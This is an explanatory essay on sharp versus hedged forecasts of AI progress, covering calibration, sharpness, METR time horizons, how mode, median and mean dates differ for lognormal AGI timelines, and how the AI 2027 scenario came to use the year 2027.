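# Sharp predictions about AI two to three years ahead: calibration, hedging and scoring

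## What a sharp prediction is and what calibration means

An AI forecast is a statement about what AI systems will be able to do, or how people will use them, by some future date. Researchers, company heads, bloggers and professional forecasters all publish them, some saying flatly that something will happen by 2028 and others giving it a 70% chance or a range of dates. The form determines what the author has committed to, and so what would make the author wrong. Most of the vocabulary for discussing this comes from meteorology, where forecasters have long issued numerical probabilities and checked them against the weather.

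A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. FrontierMath, for example, is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but it roughly means an AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Ngo (2023) suggested a sliding scale instead of a single threshold in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. A "t-AGI" beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at exams and short articles, and a one-month AGI would have to beat them at supervising large projects.

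METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures something narrower on a similar scale. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it times skilled professionals on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs an AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% METR time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. Task length here measures difficulty by how long people need, not how long the AI takes. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of tasks around that length, always failed on about a third, and succeeded only sometimes on the rest.

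### One claim in five forms

The METR time horizon suits an invented example because it is a single number. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that the best models had a time horizon of about one working week in November 2026, and that it was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, 40 hours would double seven times by the end of 2028, to about 5,000 hours. Growth from 2019 through 2025 was slower, at a little less than two doublings a year according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. At that slower rate, the horizon would double about four times, to about 600 hours. A threshold of 2,000 hours, roughly one working year, falls between the two projections, so an informed person could predict a result above or below it.

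Whether anyone will be able to measure such a number is a fair question. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn in their full title that capabilities are also getting harder to measure, and Cotra, who works at METR, wonders whether the concept breaks down for projects of many weeks, since people can split those into shorter pieces. Suppose all the same that METR publishes a figure on 31 December 2028. Here is one belief about it, written five ways:

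1. "The best public model will have a 50% METR time horizon of at least 2,000 hours."
2. "The best public model will probably have a 50% METR time horizon of at least 2,000 hours."
3. "There is a 70% chance that the figure will be at least 2,000 hours."
4. "The median estimate is 4,000 hours, with an 80% range from 800 to 20,000."
5. "10% below 800 hours; 20% from 800 to 2,000; 20% from 2,000 to 4,000; 40% from 4,000 to 20,000; 10% above 20,000."

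The flat assertion rules out every figure below 2,000, so the author is wrong if METR publishes 1,900 and equally right if it publishes 2,100 or 50,000. The reader also can't tell how sure the author was.

Adding "probably" removes the risk, because the author can point to the qualifier if the result is 1,900 hours and take the credit if it is 2,100. The word carries some information, but less than its users suppose. The CIA's Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalled a 1951 intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. Readers at the State Department had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds, and when Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, their figures ran from 20% to 80%. Kent drew up a table that fixed "probable" at 75%, give or take about 12 points, but it never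 became standard. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski collected judgements from more than 5,000 people, who still attached very different numbers to the same phrases.

AI forecasters also use vague words for probability. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who are behind the scenario AI 2027, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff will "likely" arrive in 2027. Readers can't tell from that word alone whether they mean 60% or 90%.

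The 70% version is also consistent with either outcome, but it denies that the chance is 50% or 95%. That denial can be tested once there are enough similar forecasts to count how often they come true. A lower bound alone rules out fewer probabilities. Ngo published a list of things neural networks would do by the end of 2025, with "more than 50%" attached, which fits a belief of 51% as well as one of 99%. A reader asked whether the figure applied to each item or to the whole list. The difference is large, because if ten independent claims each have a 60% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them do is 0.6%.

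With the median and range, the author predicts the number itself instead of whether it will reach a threshold. The author now gives a 10% chance to a figure below 800 hours and a 10% chance to one above 20,000. A result of 500 would be a miss, but the author expected a result outside the range one time in five. The chance of reaching 2,000 hours is no longer exact, but it must be between 50% and 90% because 2,000 lies between the bottom of the range and the median.

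In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best METR time horizon at the end of the year, with a 60% range from about 15 hours (the 20th percentile) to about 40 (the 80th). By March, after one new model, Cotra considered the forecast much too low.

The full distribution gives a probability for every interval it lists, and the other versions follow from it. The top three intervals add up to a 70% probability of at least 2,000 hours. Half the probability lies on each side of 4,000 hours, and removing the lowest and highest 10% leaves a range of 800 to 20,000. A reader can't recover the distribution from the flat assertion. The distribution doesn't strictly rule out any result, but its author has stated how surprising each one would be.

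In principle these are five ways to report the same belief, but people often have no settled probability distribution to report. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, describes a 2016 survey in which Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers the same things in different forms. When asked for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of managing a certain image-classification task, they answered 2020. When asked for the chance that AI would manage it by 2026, they also said 50%, even though that date allowed six more years.

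### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Dawid gives the standard version in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, where, across all the occasions on which the forecaster said 30%, the event should happen 30% of the time in the long run. Likewise, a forecaster's 75% ranges should contain the true value three times out of four.

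Sharpness is how narrow a forecast's ranges are, or how close its probabilities are to 0% or 100%. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) point out that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration depends on both the forecasts and the events. So a reader can judge sharpness on the day of publication but has to wait for the outcomes to judge calibration.

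Take ten invented yes-or-no claims about AI and three invented forecasters.

| Claim | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Came true? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Ann | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Ben | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Cleo | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

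Ann is calibrated because four of the five claims at 80% came true, and one of the five at 20%. Ben is calibrated too, since half of the ten claims came true. Cleo's predictions are as sharp as possible but not calibrated, because one "certain" claim turned out false and one "impossible" claim came true.

Ben always gives the base rate, which is how often claims of this sort come true overall. This makes him calibrated, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide which of the ten developments to prepare for. Dawid noted that a weather forecaster who always quoted the long-run frequency of rain would also pass the calibration test.

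*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) explains what is missing by splitting forecasting into two jobs, sorting cases into bins and putting the right number on each bin. Knowledge of the subject shows in the sorting. Ann and Cleo sorted the claims identically, so changing Cleo's 100% to 80% and 0% to 20% gives Ann's row. Ben is calibrated but put all ten claims in one bin, so no relabelling can improve Ben's row. On the Brier score, a common formula that counts both jobs, Ann does best and overconfident Cleo still beats Ben. The paper also cites a 1998 result that some procedures guarantee calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does, without any knowledge of weather.

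The same is true of ranges. Gneiting and colleagues simulated a quantity that depends on a changing background state. An expert who can see the state needs an 80% range about 2.6 units wide, while a forecaster who knows only the historical record needs one about 3.6 units wide. Both ranges contain the outcome 80% of the time, but the expert's is more useful because it is narrower. Their rule is to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated, so sharpness counts in a forecaster's favour only once the probabilities can be trusted.

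Calibration does not apply to a single claim. The flat assertion about 2,000 hours will be right or wrong on 31 December 2028, and a single case can only have a frequency of 0% or 100%. The same is true of a single 70% forecast. *The calibration question* (1984) therefore treats calibration as a feature of the assessor's entire body of opinion. A 70% forecast can be grouped with other 70% forecasts, and their hit rate compared with 70%. A group of flat assertions also has a hit rate, but no stated probability to compare it with, unless readers take "will" to mean 100%, in which case a single miss makes the group miscalibrated.

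Checking calibration takes a fairly large number of predictions. Ann's row was constructed to match perfectly, but real results vary by chance. If a forecaster's 80% judgements are exactly right, then out of five independent claims, four will come true only 41% of the time, all five 33% of the time, and three or fewer 26% of the time. Forecasts about AI are also rarely independent. Dawid discusses a forecaster who finds that 80% of a long list of seemingly unrelated quantities came out above the medians given for them. One conclusion an earlier author drew was that the judgements had been related all along because the same person made them. Ten predictions for 2028 that all assume a 3.6-month doubling time will tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide much less evidence about calibration than ten independent predictions would.

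### Why two to three years is an awkward distance

The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and the date on which somebody can settle it. (METR's measure is a different thing, and keeps its full name for that reason.)

Three months ahead, existing products largely determine the answer. From a starting point of 40 hours, the fast doubling pace leads to about 70 hours after three months and the slow one to about 55. METR could hardly tell those apart, since its estimate of roughly 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that changed Cotra's mind, had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. After 25 months, the fast pace leads to 5,000 hours and the slow one to 600, so the forecaster's view of the trend accounts for nearly all of the answer. Trends in this measure are also hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found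 that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

A forecaster who looks thirty years ahead will probably never have to answer for the forecast. Alexander describes "Platt's Law", the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always seem to land about thirty years out, which is within the audience's lifetime but probably beyond the forecaster's career. An author who names a date two or three years away knows they will most likely still be publishing when it arrives. Ngo expected most of the items on the list to take closer to two years, but set the published deadline 2.75 years away to leave a margin for readers who would grade by other standards. One reader set up prediction markets on the claims, and another later suggested checking them.

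Forecasters get little practice at predicting two to three years ahead. Dawid's weather forecaster learns today whether yesterday's forecast was any good and can adjust before making tomorrow's. Dawid contrasts this with an imaginary forecaster who issues a whole year of daily forecasts on 31 December and then retires. Someone who publishes a list of predictions for the end of 2028 is in much the same position. A forecaster who began in 2016 with a horizon of two and a half years, and waited for each batch of results before making new predictions, would have completed four rounds by the end of 2026.

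Forecasting tournaments exist partly to supply the missing feedback. Many people answer the same questions, and the organisers score the answers against what happened. A well-known example is Metaculus, a website that Alexander likens to a giant tournament with several thousand questions. Some of its users are superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for people with unusually good records on such questions, whether or not they are experts in the subject. But Alexander says most Metaculus questions are about things that will happen within a month or a year. A good record there is evidence of skill over those periods, and applying it to forecasts for the end of 2028 means assuming that the skill carries over to longer ones.

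## What a single date or number stands for

AI forecasts often reach the public as a single date. Someone who says "AGI in two years" may mean the mode, the most likely arrival time, or the median, the date by which they think the chance of arrival reaches 50%. They may also mean the mean, the average of all possible arrival times weighted by probability. Or they may mean an early percentile, such as the date by which they think there is a 10% or 25% chance and a careful person would want to be ready. These dates can be years apart.

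*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that in February 2026 forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. One reader could summarize this forecast as "maybe three years" and another as "about seven".

People also tend to leave out the label when they repeat a forecast. The Decoder's headline *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* gives both the probability and the date. ("Minimal AGI" is Legg's term for an AI that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically do.) Further down, the article gives the median without the 50%, saying only that Legg believes minimal AGI could arrive in roughly two years.

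According to a summary by the news aggregator Pulse Augur, Koby Lewis argued in the blog post *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* that such a timeline more commonly refers to the median or some other percentile, and that this meaning is also more practical.

### One belief, three dates

The dates differ because the distribution is lopsided. AGI can't arrive in the past, but it could take another fifty years, so the probability is concentrated in the near future and trails off in a long tail. A lognormal distribution is a convenient way to describe a waiting time like this. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows the ordinary bell curve. Its median and sigma, the standard deviation of that logarithm, define the distribution.

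Take an invented forecaster who, in April 2025, has a median of 4 years and a sigma of 0.8. The other two summaries follow from these:

- mode = median × e^(−sigma²) = 4 × e^(−0.64) ≈ 2.1 years
- mean = median × e^(sigma²/2) = 4 × e^(0.32) ≈ 5.5 years

| Summary | Years after April 2025 | Date | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1.4 | September 2026 | 10% |
| Mode | 2.1 | May 2027 | 21% |
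| Median | 4.0 | April 2029 | 50% |
| Mean | 5.5 | October 2030 | 66% |

The forecaster can honestly say "most likely mid-2027", "even odds by April 2029" or "late 2030 on average" without changing their mind about anything.

The chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is about 32%. That date is 2.75 years after April 2025. The natural logarithm of 2.75/4 is −0.375, and dividing by 0.8 gives −0.47, so the date lies 0.47 standard deviations below the middle of the bell curve. About 32% of a bell curve lies below that point. 2027 is the most likely calendar year, at 17%, compared with 13% for 2026 and 15% for 2028. But a listener who takes "2027" to mean "probably by the end of 2027" has turned a 32% chance into one above 50%.

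Greater uncertainty moves the mode and the mean in opposite directions. If the forecaster keeps the median at 4 years but raises sigma to 1.2, the mode moves earlier, to March 2026, and the mean moves later, to mid-2033. So a person who becomes less sure when AGI will arrive, but still thinks the odds are even by April 2029, has to give an earlier "most likely" date. I doubt many listeners would guess that from the date alone. The mode also depends on the scale. On a graph of the logarithm of the waiting time, the same belief peaks at 4 years, while the median is 4 years on either scale.

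Published forecasts have the same gap. One reviewer of the scenario *AI 2027* pointed out that when it came out in April 2025, the distributions for AGI on Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold peaked around the end of 2027 but had medians in 2031. Legg's 2009 forecast had its mode near 2025 and its mean near 2028, according to Aigazine's *AGI Probability Forecast from 2009 Points to 2028 Timeline*.

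Another problem with the mean is that AGI may never arrive, and "never" has no date to average. If the invented forecaster gives "never" a 10% chance, the mean is undefined, or infinite if "never" counts as an infinite wait. The median only moves from April to September 2029, because it depends on when the cumulative probability reaches 50%, not on what happens afterwards. Lewis gave this as a reason for preferring percentiles. A forecaster can still give the mean assuming AGI does arrive, but has to state that assumption.

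Very long tails make even the mean hard to use. One forecast of superintelligence by Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had its 10th percentile in 2027 and its 90th in 2195, so its mean depends heavily on guesses about the next century.

Quantities work the same way as dates. The invented forecast of the METR time horizon at the end of 2028 had a median of 4,000 hours and an 80% range from 800 to 20,000. If that distribution is lognormal, its mode is about 830 hours, near the bottom of the range, and its mean is about 8,800.

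*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) argues that whoever asks for a single-number forecast should either name the target, such as the mean or the median, or announce the scoring formula in advance. If the penalty is the square of the error, the mean is the best answer, because large misses are penalised so heavily that leaning towards the long tail lowers the expected penalty. If the penalty is the size of the error, the median is best. Businesses often use the error as a percentage of the outcome, and the paper warns that this favours severe underforecasts. In the time-horizon example, the best answer under that formula would be about 830 hours, which the forecaster thinks has roughly a 90% chance of being too low.

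### Why a step-by-step story comes out early

A scenario describes the future as a series of events, and its final date is whenever that series ends. *AI 2027* was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing to an ending, after which the draft was scrapped and the process repeated. At each stage, a writer naturally chooses whatever seems most likely to happen next, which usually doesn't include a major delay.

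In an online discussion of the scenario, one commenter compared this to planning a project at work. The commenter's best estimate for the whole project might be 6 months, but a step-by-step plan would add up to 4. The other 2 months are a buffer for expected and unexpected delays.

Suppose a project has four independent steps, and each has a 70% chance of taking one month and a 30% chance of taking three. One month is the most likely length for every step, so the plan adds up to four months. But the chance that all four steps take one month is only 0.7⁴, or 24%. The most likely total is six months, two more than planned, because there is a 41% chance that exactly one step is delayed. The mean is 6.4 months.

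The four-month plan is still the most likely single sequence of events, because the chance that any particular step is delayed while the other three are on time is only about 10%. The most likely sequence can therefore end earlier than the most likely end date.

Lifland gave a similar example in a 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP, *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, an author who always writes down the most likely outcome will leave it out every month. But the chance of no such event in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is about 37%, so a story without one leaves out something that was more likely than not to happen. Lifland thought the team should probably have included more surprises, though critics could then easily have attacked whichever unlikely event the team chose.

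A story that leaves out surprises tends to be early, because surprises can delay AGI by more than they can bring it forward. If AGI is two and a half years away, a breakthrough can bring it forward by two and a half years at most, while a war over Taiwan or a strict law could delay it by ten. The reviewer who compared the prediction sites made much the same argument when the scenario came out, and predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast.

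A story whose dates fall before its author's own median won't necessarily be early compared with real events, because that median could be too late.

### How the scenario got its year

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* includes dated AGI forecasts from two of the AI 2027 scenario's authors. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the project to produce the scenario. His median for AGI fell to 2027 in December 2022 and was still 2027 when the team began the first draft in January 2024. Lifland's median at that point was 2038.

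In February 2025 Kokotajlo, the lead author, moved his median to 2028, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps that would remain after AI had mastered existing benchmarks. By publication in April, Lifland's median had fallen to 2031. So the year in the title was earlier than both medians, but it had been Kokotajlo's median for most of the time they were writing.

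The team considered moving the story back a year. Kokotajlo explained that this would have taken a lot of time without changing the implications much, and that they would have rewritten it if their modelling had made 2027 look implausible. Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, said in *Introducing AI 2027* that the scenario kept its year because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and "because it would be annoying to change".

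Lifland said the story followed Kokotajlo's dates because it was meant to represent one person's view, which seemed better than design by committee. On AXRP, he said that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it.

In the scenario's introduction, the authors called it their "best guess", but they said in a footnote that their medians were somewhat later than 2027. They described the speed of AI progress during 2027 as roughly a median guess, with anything up to about five times slower or faster still plausible. Alexander suggested thinking of the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about 80% of possible futures would be slower.

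These descriptions can be consistent. In the lognormal example, the mode falls at the 21st percentile of arrival dates, so there is a 79% probability of a later arrival, very close to Alexander's figure. But a reader must picture a lopsided distribution to see that a "best guess" can also be a fast scenario.

One reader objected that with medians of 2028 and 2031, the team should have set the story in 2029 or 2030, and that choosing the most likely year felt a bit disingenuous. The reader's worry was that if 2027 passed without the predicted events, the public would conclude that tech people are always wrong and miss the point of the scenario. (Events had been running at about 70–90% of its pace, according to the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).)

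Lifland replied that a mode is fine as long as it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the author is open about using it. Another commenter suggested the year was chosen partly because a concrete, early date would spread better, but Lifland said this hadn't been an explicit consideration.

For a lognormal distribution, the mode's percentile depends only on sigma. It is the 21st when sigma is 0.8 and drops below the 15th once sigma passes about 1.04. At 1.2 it is about the 12th, so the percentile condition in Lifland's rule would keep that forecaster from presenting March 2026 as the date to expect.

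The year 2027 seems to meet the condition. Lifland noted that the team's updated models still gave a 25–40% chance that AI could take over coding at an AI company by the end of 2027, though their medians for that milestone were 2029 and 2030. The chance of full AGI by the end of 2027 would be somewhat lower, since the scenario places AGI after automated coding.

The team did less well on openness. Kokotajlo had mentioned the later medians in interviews and in the footnote, but it was not until 22 November 2025 that the team added a plain statement to the introduction of *AI 2027* that 2027 was the modal year and the medians were later. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently.

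When the group released a new model, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others compared the old mode of 2027 with the date the new model produced when every input was set to its median. That date isn't a mode, and it can also differ a good deal from the model's median date, which comes from running many simulations with varying inputs. The displayed inputs were also Lifland's, but the articles treated the result as Kokotajlo's view. Part of the apparent change in the forecast therefore came from switching to a different statistic and a different forecaster.

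A member of the team later said that only one of their own three favourite titles from an internal survey, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better in hindsight. That title has no year in it, although the web address paired with it in the survey did.

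## The case for committing to one answer and the case for giving a range

A forecaster with a whole distribution in mind can publish all of it, a single date, or something in between. A narrow answer is more useful when it is right, but more likely to be wrong. In the 1990s, psychologists used general-knowledge questions to study how people make this trade-off.

### How much accuracy people give up for a narrow answer

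*Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports three studies in which people ranked competing estimates of the same quantity. In one example, the researchers told participants that the United Nations had 159 member countries in 1987 and asked them to compare the estimates "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". Only the wide range contained the correct answer, but 90% of participants preferred the narrow one, according to *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997).

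In Yaniv and Foster's *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (1990), participants imagined being a senator who gets quick estimates from two aides. In one example, one aide put federal education spending at $20 to 40 billion and the other at $18 to 20 billion. The true figure was $22.5 billion. Participants chose which aide they would rather consult in future, and a formula that weighed error against the width of the range predicted their preferences.

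The formula measures error relative to the precision the author claimed, by dividing the distance from the middle of the range to the truth by the width of the range. If the true value is 159, the range "140 to 150" scores 14 divided by 10, or 1.4, and "130 to 132" scores 28 divided by 2, or 14. The paper's everyday example is two people who both arrive at 5:15. The one who promised to come at "5:00" seems later than the one who promised "fivish".

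So people like narrow answers but hold the people who give them to the precision claimed. The winning estimate in the UN question missed by only nine countries, but AI forecasts two to three years ahead can miss by much more. If someone predicts a METR time horizon of 4,000 to 5,000 hours at the end of 2028, and progress instead follows the slower historical trend to about 600, the error is almost four times the width of the range. The UN result is not evidence that readers would forgive an error that large.

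People also give ranges that are too narrow. In the 1997 paper, 43 participants gave ranges for 42 quantities, such as the height of Mount Everest, and were supposed to be 95% sure of each. The ranges contained the truth 43% of the time. To reach 95%, the median participant would have had to make every range 17 times as wide. If someone put the US population at 200 to 260 million, a range even five times as wide would run from 80 to 380 million, and one 17 times as wide would start below zero. Experts seem to have the same problem. The paper cites business managers whose 90% ranges for quantities in their own industries contained the truth only 38% to 58% of the time.

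Yaniv and Foster suggest reading an intuitive range as a signal of how large an error to expect. Participants tended to make larger errors on the questions for which they gave wider ranges. This is a sensible way to read an AI forecaster's "80% range" if the forecaster has never checked how often such ranges come true, because the width is still informative even though the 80% may not be.

Timing adds to the pressure to give a precise answer, because readers can see how informative a forecast is right away but can't judge its accuracy until the outcome is known. An AI forecaster may get credit for precision for two or three years before anyone finds out whether the answer was right.

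Knowing little doesn't necessarily make people more cautious. When Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let participants choose how precise to be, those with little knowledge often gave answers they weren't confident in, because an answer vague enough to be safe would have been uninformative. They could say "don't know" instead when that option was available. Interviewers who ask what year AGI will arrive rarely offer it.

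### Calibration before sharpness

Gneiting and colleagues' rule is to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated, so a forecaster can't give up accuracy to gain precision. A single range that narrowly misses, like "140 to 150", is acceptable, since even good ranges miss sometimes. But a forecaster whose 95% ranges contain the truth 43% of the time breaks the rule, however informative the ranges are.

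Gneiting and colleagues motivated the rule with a simulation that also included a forecaster who assigned each forecast at random to one of three students, all of whom made systematic mistakes. This forecaster also looked nearly perfect on the standard graphical check for calibration, so the check couldn't identify the expert. Wallis, in *Evaluating density forecasts*, objected that the example had some unrealistic features.

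Readers of AI forecasts often can't apply the rule, because few people have enough settled forecasts made two to three years ahead. A reader who meets a new forecast for the end of 2028 can judge little besides how sharp it is, which favours the narrow answer.

Evidence from economics suggests that extreme forecasts two to three years ahead deserve some suspicion. Halperin and Mazlish examined average survey forecasts of the economies of 89 countries, going back as far as 1989. At every horizon, including two years or more, unusually high forecasts tended to be too high and unusually low ones too low. An economist with an extreme two-year forecast would therefore usually do better to move it towards a more typical value. It is less clear what counts as typical for AI. If a capability has been doubling every few months, a forecast of a hundredfold increase may only continue the trend.

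### The case for committing

Readers can learn something when a flat claim turns out to be wrong. The invented 80% range for the METR time horizon at the end of 2028 ran from 800 hours, a little above the slow trend, to 20,000 hours, four times the fast one, so very different kinds of progress would all count as a hit. Someone who predicts "at least 2,000 hours" has ruled out the slow trend.

Committing to a story also gives other people something to disagree with. *AI 2027* encouraged readers to debate and counter its scenario, and announced plans to give prizes for the best alternatives. It is hard to write a counter-scenario to a median of 2031, because two people can share that median for different reasons. One may expect slow research, while the other expects fast research followed by strict regulation. Anyone writing a month-by-month story has to specify how fast research goes and how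 strictly it is regulated.

For example, one critic argued that if language models generalised poorly, the scenario's "superhuman coder" would be weaker than it sounded, good at software tasks with clear feedback but bad at open-ended ones. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the term meant an AI that could automate even messy, open-ended research engineering. If AI couldn't do that, the predicted superhuman coder would not have arrived. Under the critic's reading, the prediction could have come true without the ability that mattered to the rest of the story.

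The team's forecasting model served a similar purpose. One of its defenders said the team published a "least bad model" because showing the reasoning let others criticise it and build on it, even if the model had significant flaws. But this argument favours detail rather than a single date, because a distribution published with its working also exposes the author's assumptions.

Quillien and colleagues (2025) argue that a guess such as "Germany will win" conveys information about the whole probability distribution, not only about Germany's chance. If Germany has a 30% chance, naming it is a good summary when no rival has more than 5%, but a poor one when two rivals have 28% each. The invented AGI forecaster of the previous section gave 2027 a 17% chance and 2028 a 15% chance, so answering "2027" suggests a clear favourite when 2027 is only slightly more likely than 2028.

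People can also plan around a date. In a forum argument about whether timeline models were worth the effort, one participant thought specific forecasts helped people get past a feeling that AI was vaguely inevitable and nothing could be done. An opponent replied that timelines cause panic and lead people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the main evidence. Neither offered data on how audiences react.

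The case for committing to one answer two to three years ahead is strongest when the author expects the claim to come true, because a miss then shows that something in the author's thinking was wrong. But if the author privately gives the claim a 32% chance, as the invented forecaster did for AGI by the end of 2027, a miss is what the author expected. Readers who believed the unqualified claim will conclude that the author's whole view has failed, and the author will reasonably deny it.

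### The case for a range

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Informed people have disagreed for years about when AI will transform the world, so anyone with a narrow range must assume that many of them are mistaken. Many experts have broad distributions themselves.

Ord's main example is Kokotajlo, a well-known advocate of short timelines. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo's distribution peaked in 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divided the distribution by US presidential terms:

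- 28% in the current term
- 35% in the next term
- 13% in the term after that
- 24% later still

Someone who planned only for the most likely term would be unprepared 65% of the time. Conditions would also differ greatly between terms. If transformative AI arrived in 2028, there would probably be the same US president, the same leading AI companies and similar AI technology. By 2035, Ord suggests, an investment bubble could have burst and removed some of those companies, China could have built its own advanced chip industry, and unemployment could have changed what voters want done about AI.

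A range also lets planners weigh being early against being late, which a single date doesn't. Suppose an agency has to prepare for AGI, and each month of being late is nine times as bad as each month of being ready too soon. The best plan is to be ready by the date with a 1 in 10 chance of earlier arrival, which for the invented forecaster is September 2026. If being early and being late were equally bad, the best date would be the median, April 2029, so the forecaster's most likely date, May 2027, is wrong in both cases.

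Ord's distribution for the arrival of transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. He gives it about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, which is about how long a book takes to plan, write, publish and have an effect. A book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He thinks people who work on AI risk undervalue slow projects like this, including founding research fields and building organisations, though he also wants governments to do more to prepare for an early arrival.

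Giving a range doesn't justify choosing a convenient date from it. Ord compares someone who does this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord kept the 2038 median but said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

Greenblatt replied that a wide distribution was right but that most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave about a 25% chance of full automation of AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He also thought work aimed at an early arrival had more effect, partly because the near future is easier to plan for and partly because an early arrival would be more dangerous. He expected much of that work to still be useful if AI came later, while work aimed at a late arrival would transfer less well to an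 early one.

This disagreement depends on the chance that AI arrives early and on how valuable each kind of work is in each case. Suppose work aimed at the next two and a half years is useless if AI arrives later, and work aimed at a later arrival is useless if AI comes sooner. With a 25% chance of early arrival, the early work breaks even if it is three times as valuable when AI arrives early as the later work is when AI arrives late. If the early work is still worth half as much as the later work when AI arrives late, that threshold falls to 1.5 times. Ord's range implies about a 10% chance within three years, though for a somewhat different milestone. At 10%, the two thresholds are 9 and 4.5 times.

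Greenblatt and Ord can both reject a single date and still give different advice. Greenblatt accepts that his conclusion would be weaker if much of the work should go towards making a good future better, since that work might have more effect if AI arrives later. Another reader disputed Ord's belief that people working on AI risk already prepare heavily for an early arrival. That reader had seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) if little time remained.

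### Whether the range itself is too precise

Some critics think that a full distribution also claims too much. In a forum discussion of AI timeline models, one critic gave the example of wavering between 40 and 50 as the median for some quantity. The critic argued that, to be honest, a forecaster with no reason to favour either number should report both. The critic still considered some medians unreasonable, such as 2060 for AGI, given how fast AI was moving.

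This kind of range differs from a prediction interval. "80% likely between 2027 and 2050" describes one distribution, while "the median is somewhere between 2030 and 2034" describes a set of distributions that the author declines to choose among. The proposal still uses numbers, so it isn't a return to saying that nobody knows.

A set of probabilities is difficult to act on. In a separate discussion, Greenblatt considered a rule of taking an action only if it looks good under every probability in the set. He expected the rule to produce worse results than acting on a best estimate. He also argued that a set wide enough to include every plausible belief runs almost all the way from 0 to 1, so the rule would exclude nearly any action. That objection is less serious when the set is narrow. If the median lies between 2030 and 2034, many plans will look good across the whole range, and a planner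 can at least see which ones don't.

Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, suggests keeping the exact number and stating separately how firm it is. His example is a 12% chance that the UN will declare a famine in South Sudan within the year. Rounding it to 10%, or saying "pretty unlikely", gives the reader less information, even if it seems more modest when the figure is a quick guess. For AI, a forecaster could write "40% by the end of 2028, though a week of further research could easily move this to 25% or 55%", which warns the reader not to rely too heavily on the 40%.

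Giving a single probability, with a sentence on how firm it is, seems the better approach at two to three years, because the prediction stays definite enough to check. A forecast of "between 25% and 55%" is hard to fault after either outcome, and even a long series of such forecasts could fit very different success rates. The sentence about firmness helps before the outcome is known, particularly when two people both give 40% but one has studied the question for months.

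### Explaining uncertainty to people who don't use distributions

When friends asked when AI would arrive, one of Ord's readers tried saying that it could well be between 2030 and 2040, but most seemed to find that "pathetically vague and unhelpful". Ord says academics who give a single year instead may hope that people will hear a median, but most people treat the year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened. He expects such complaints in 2027, because many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction when it was meant as an illustration.

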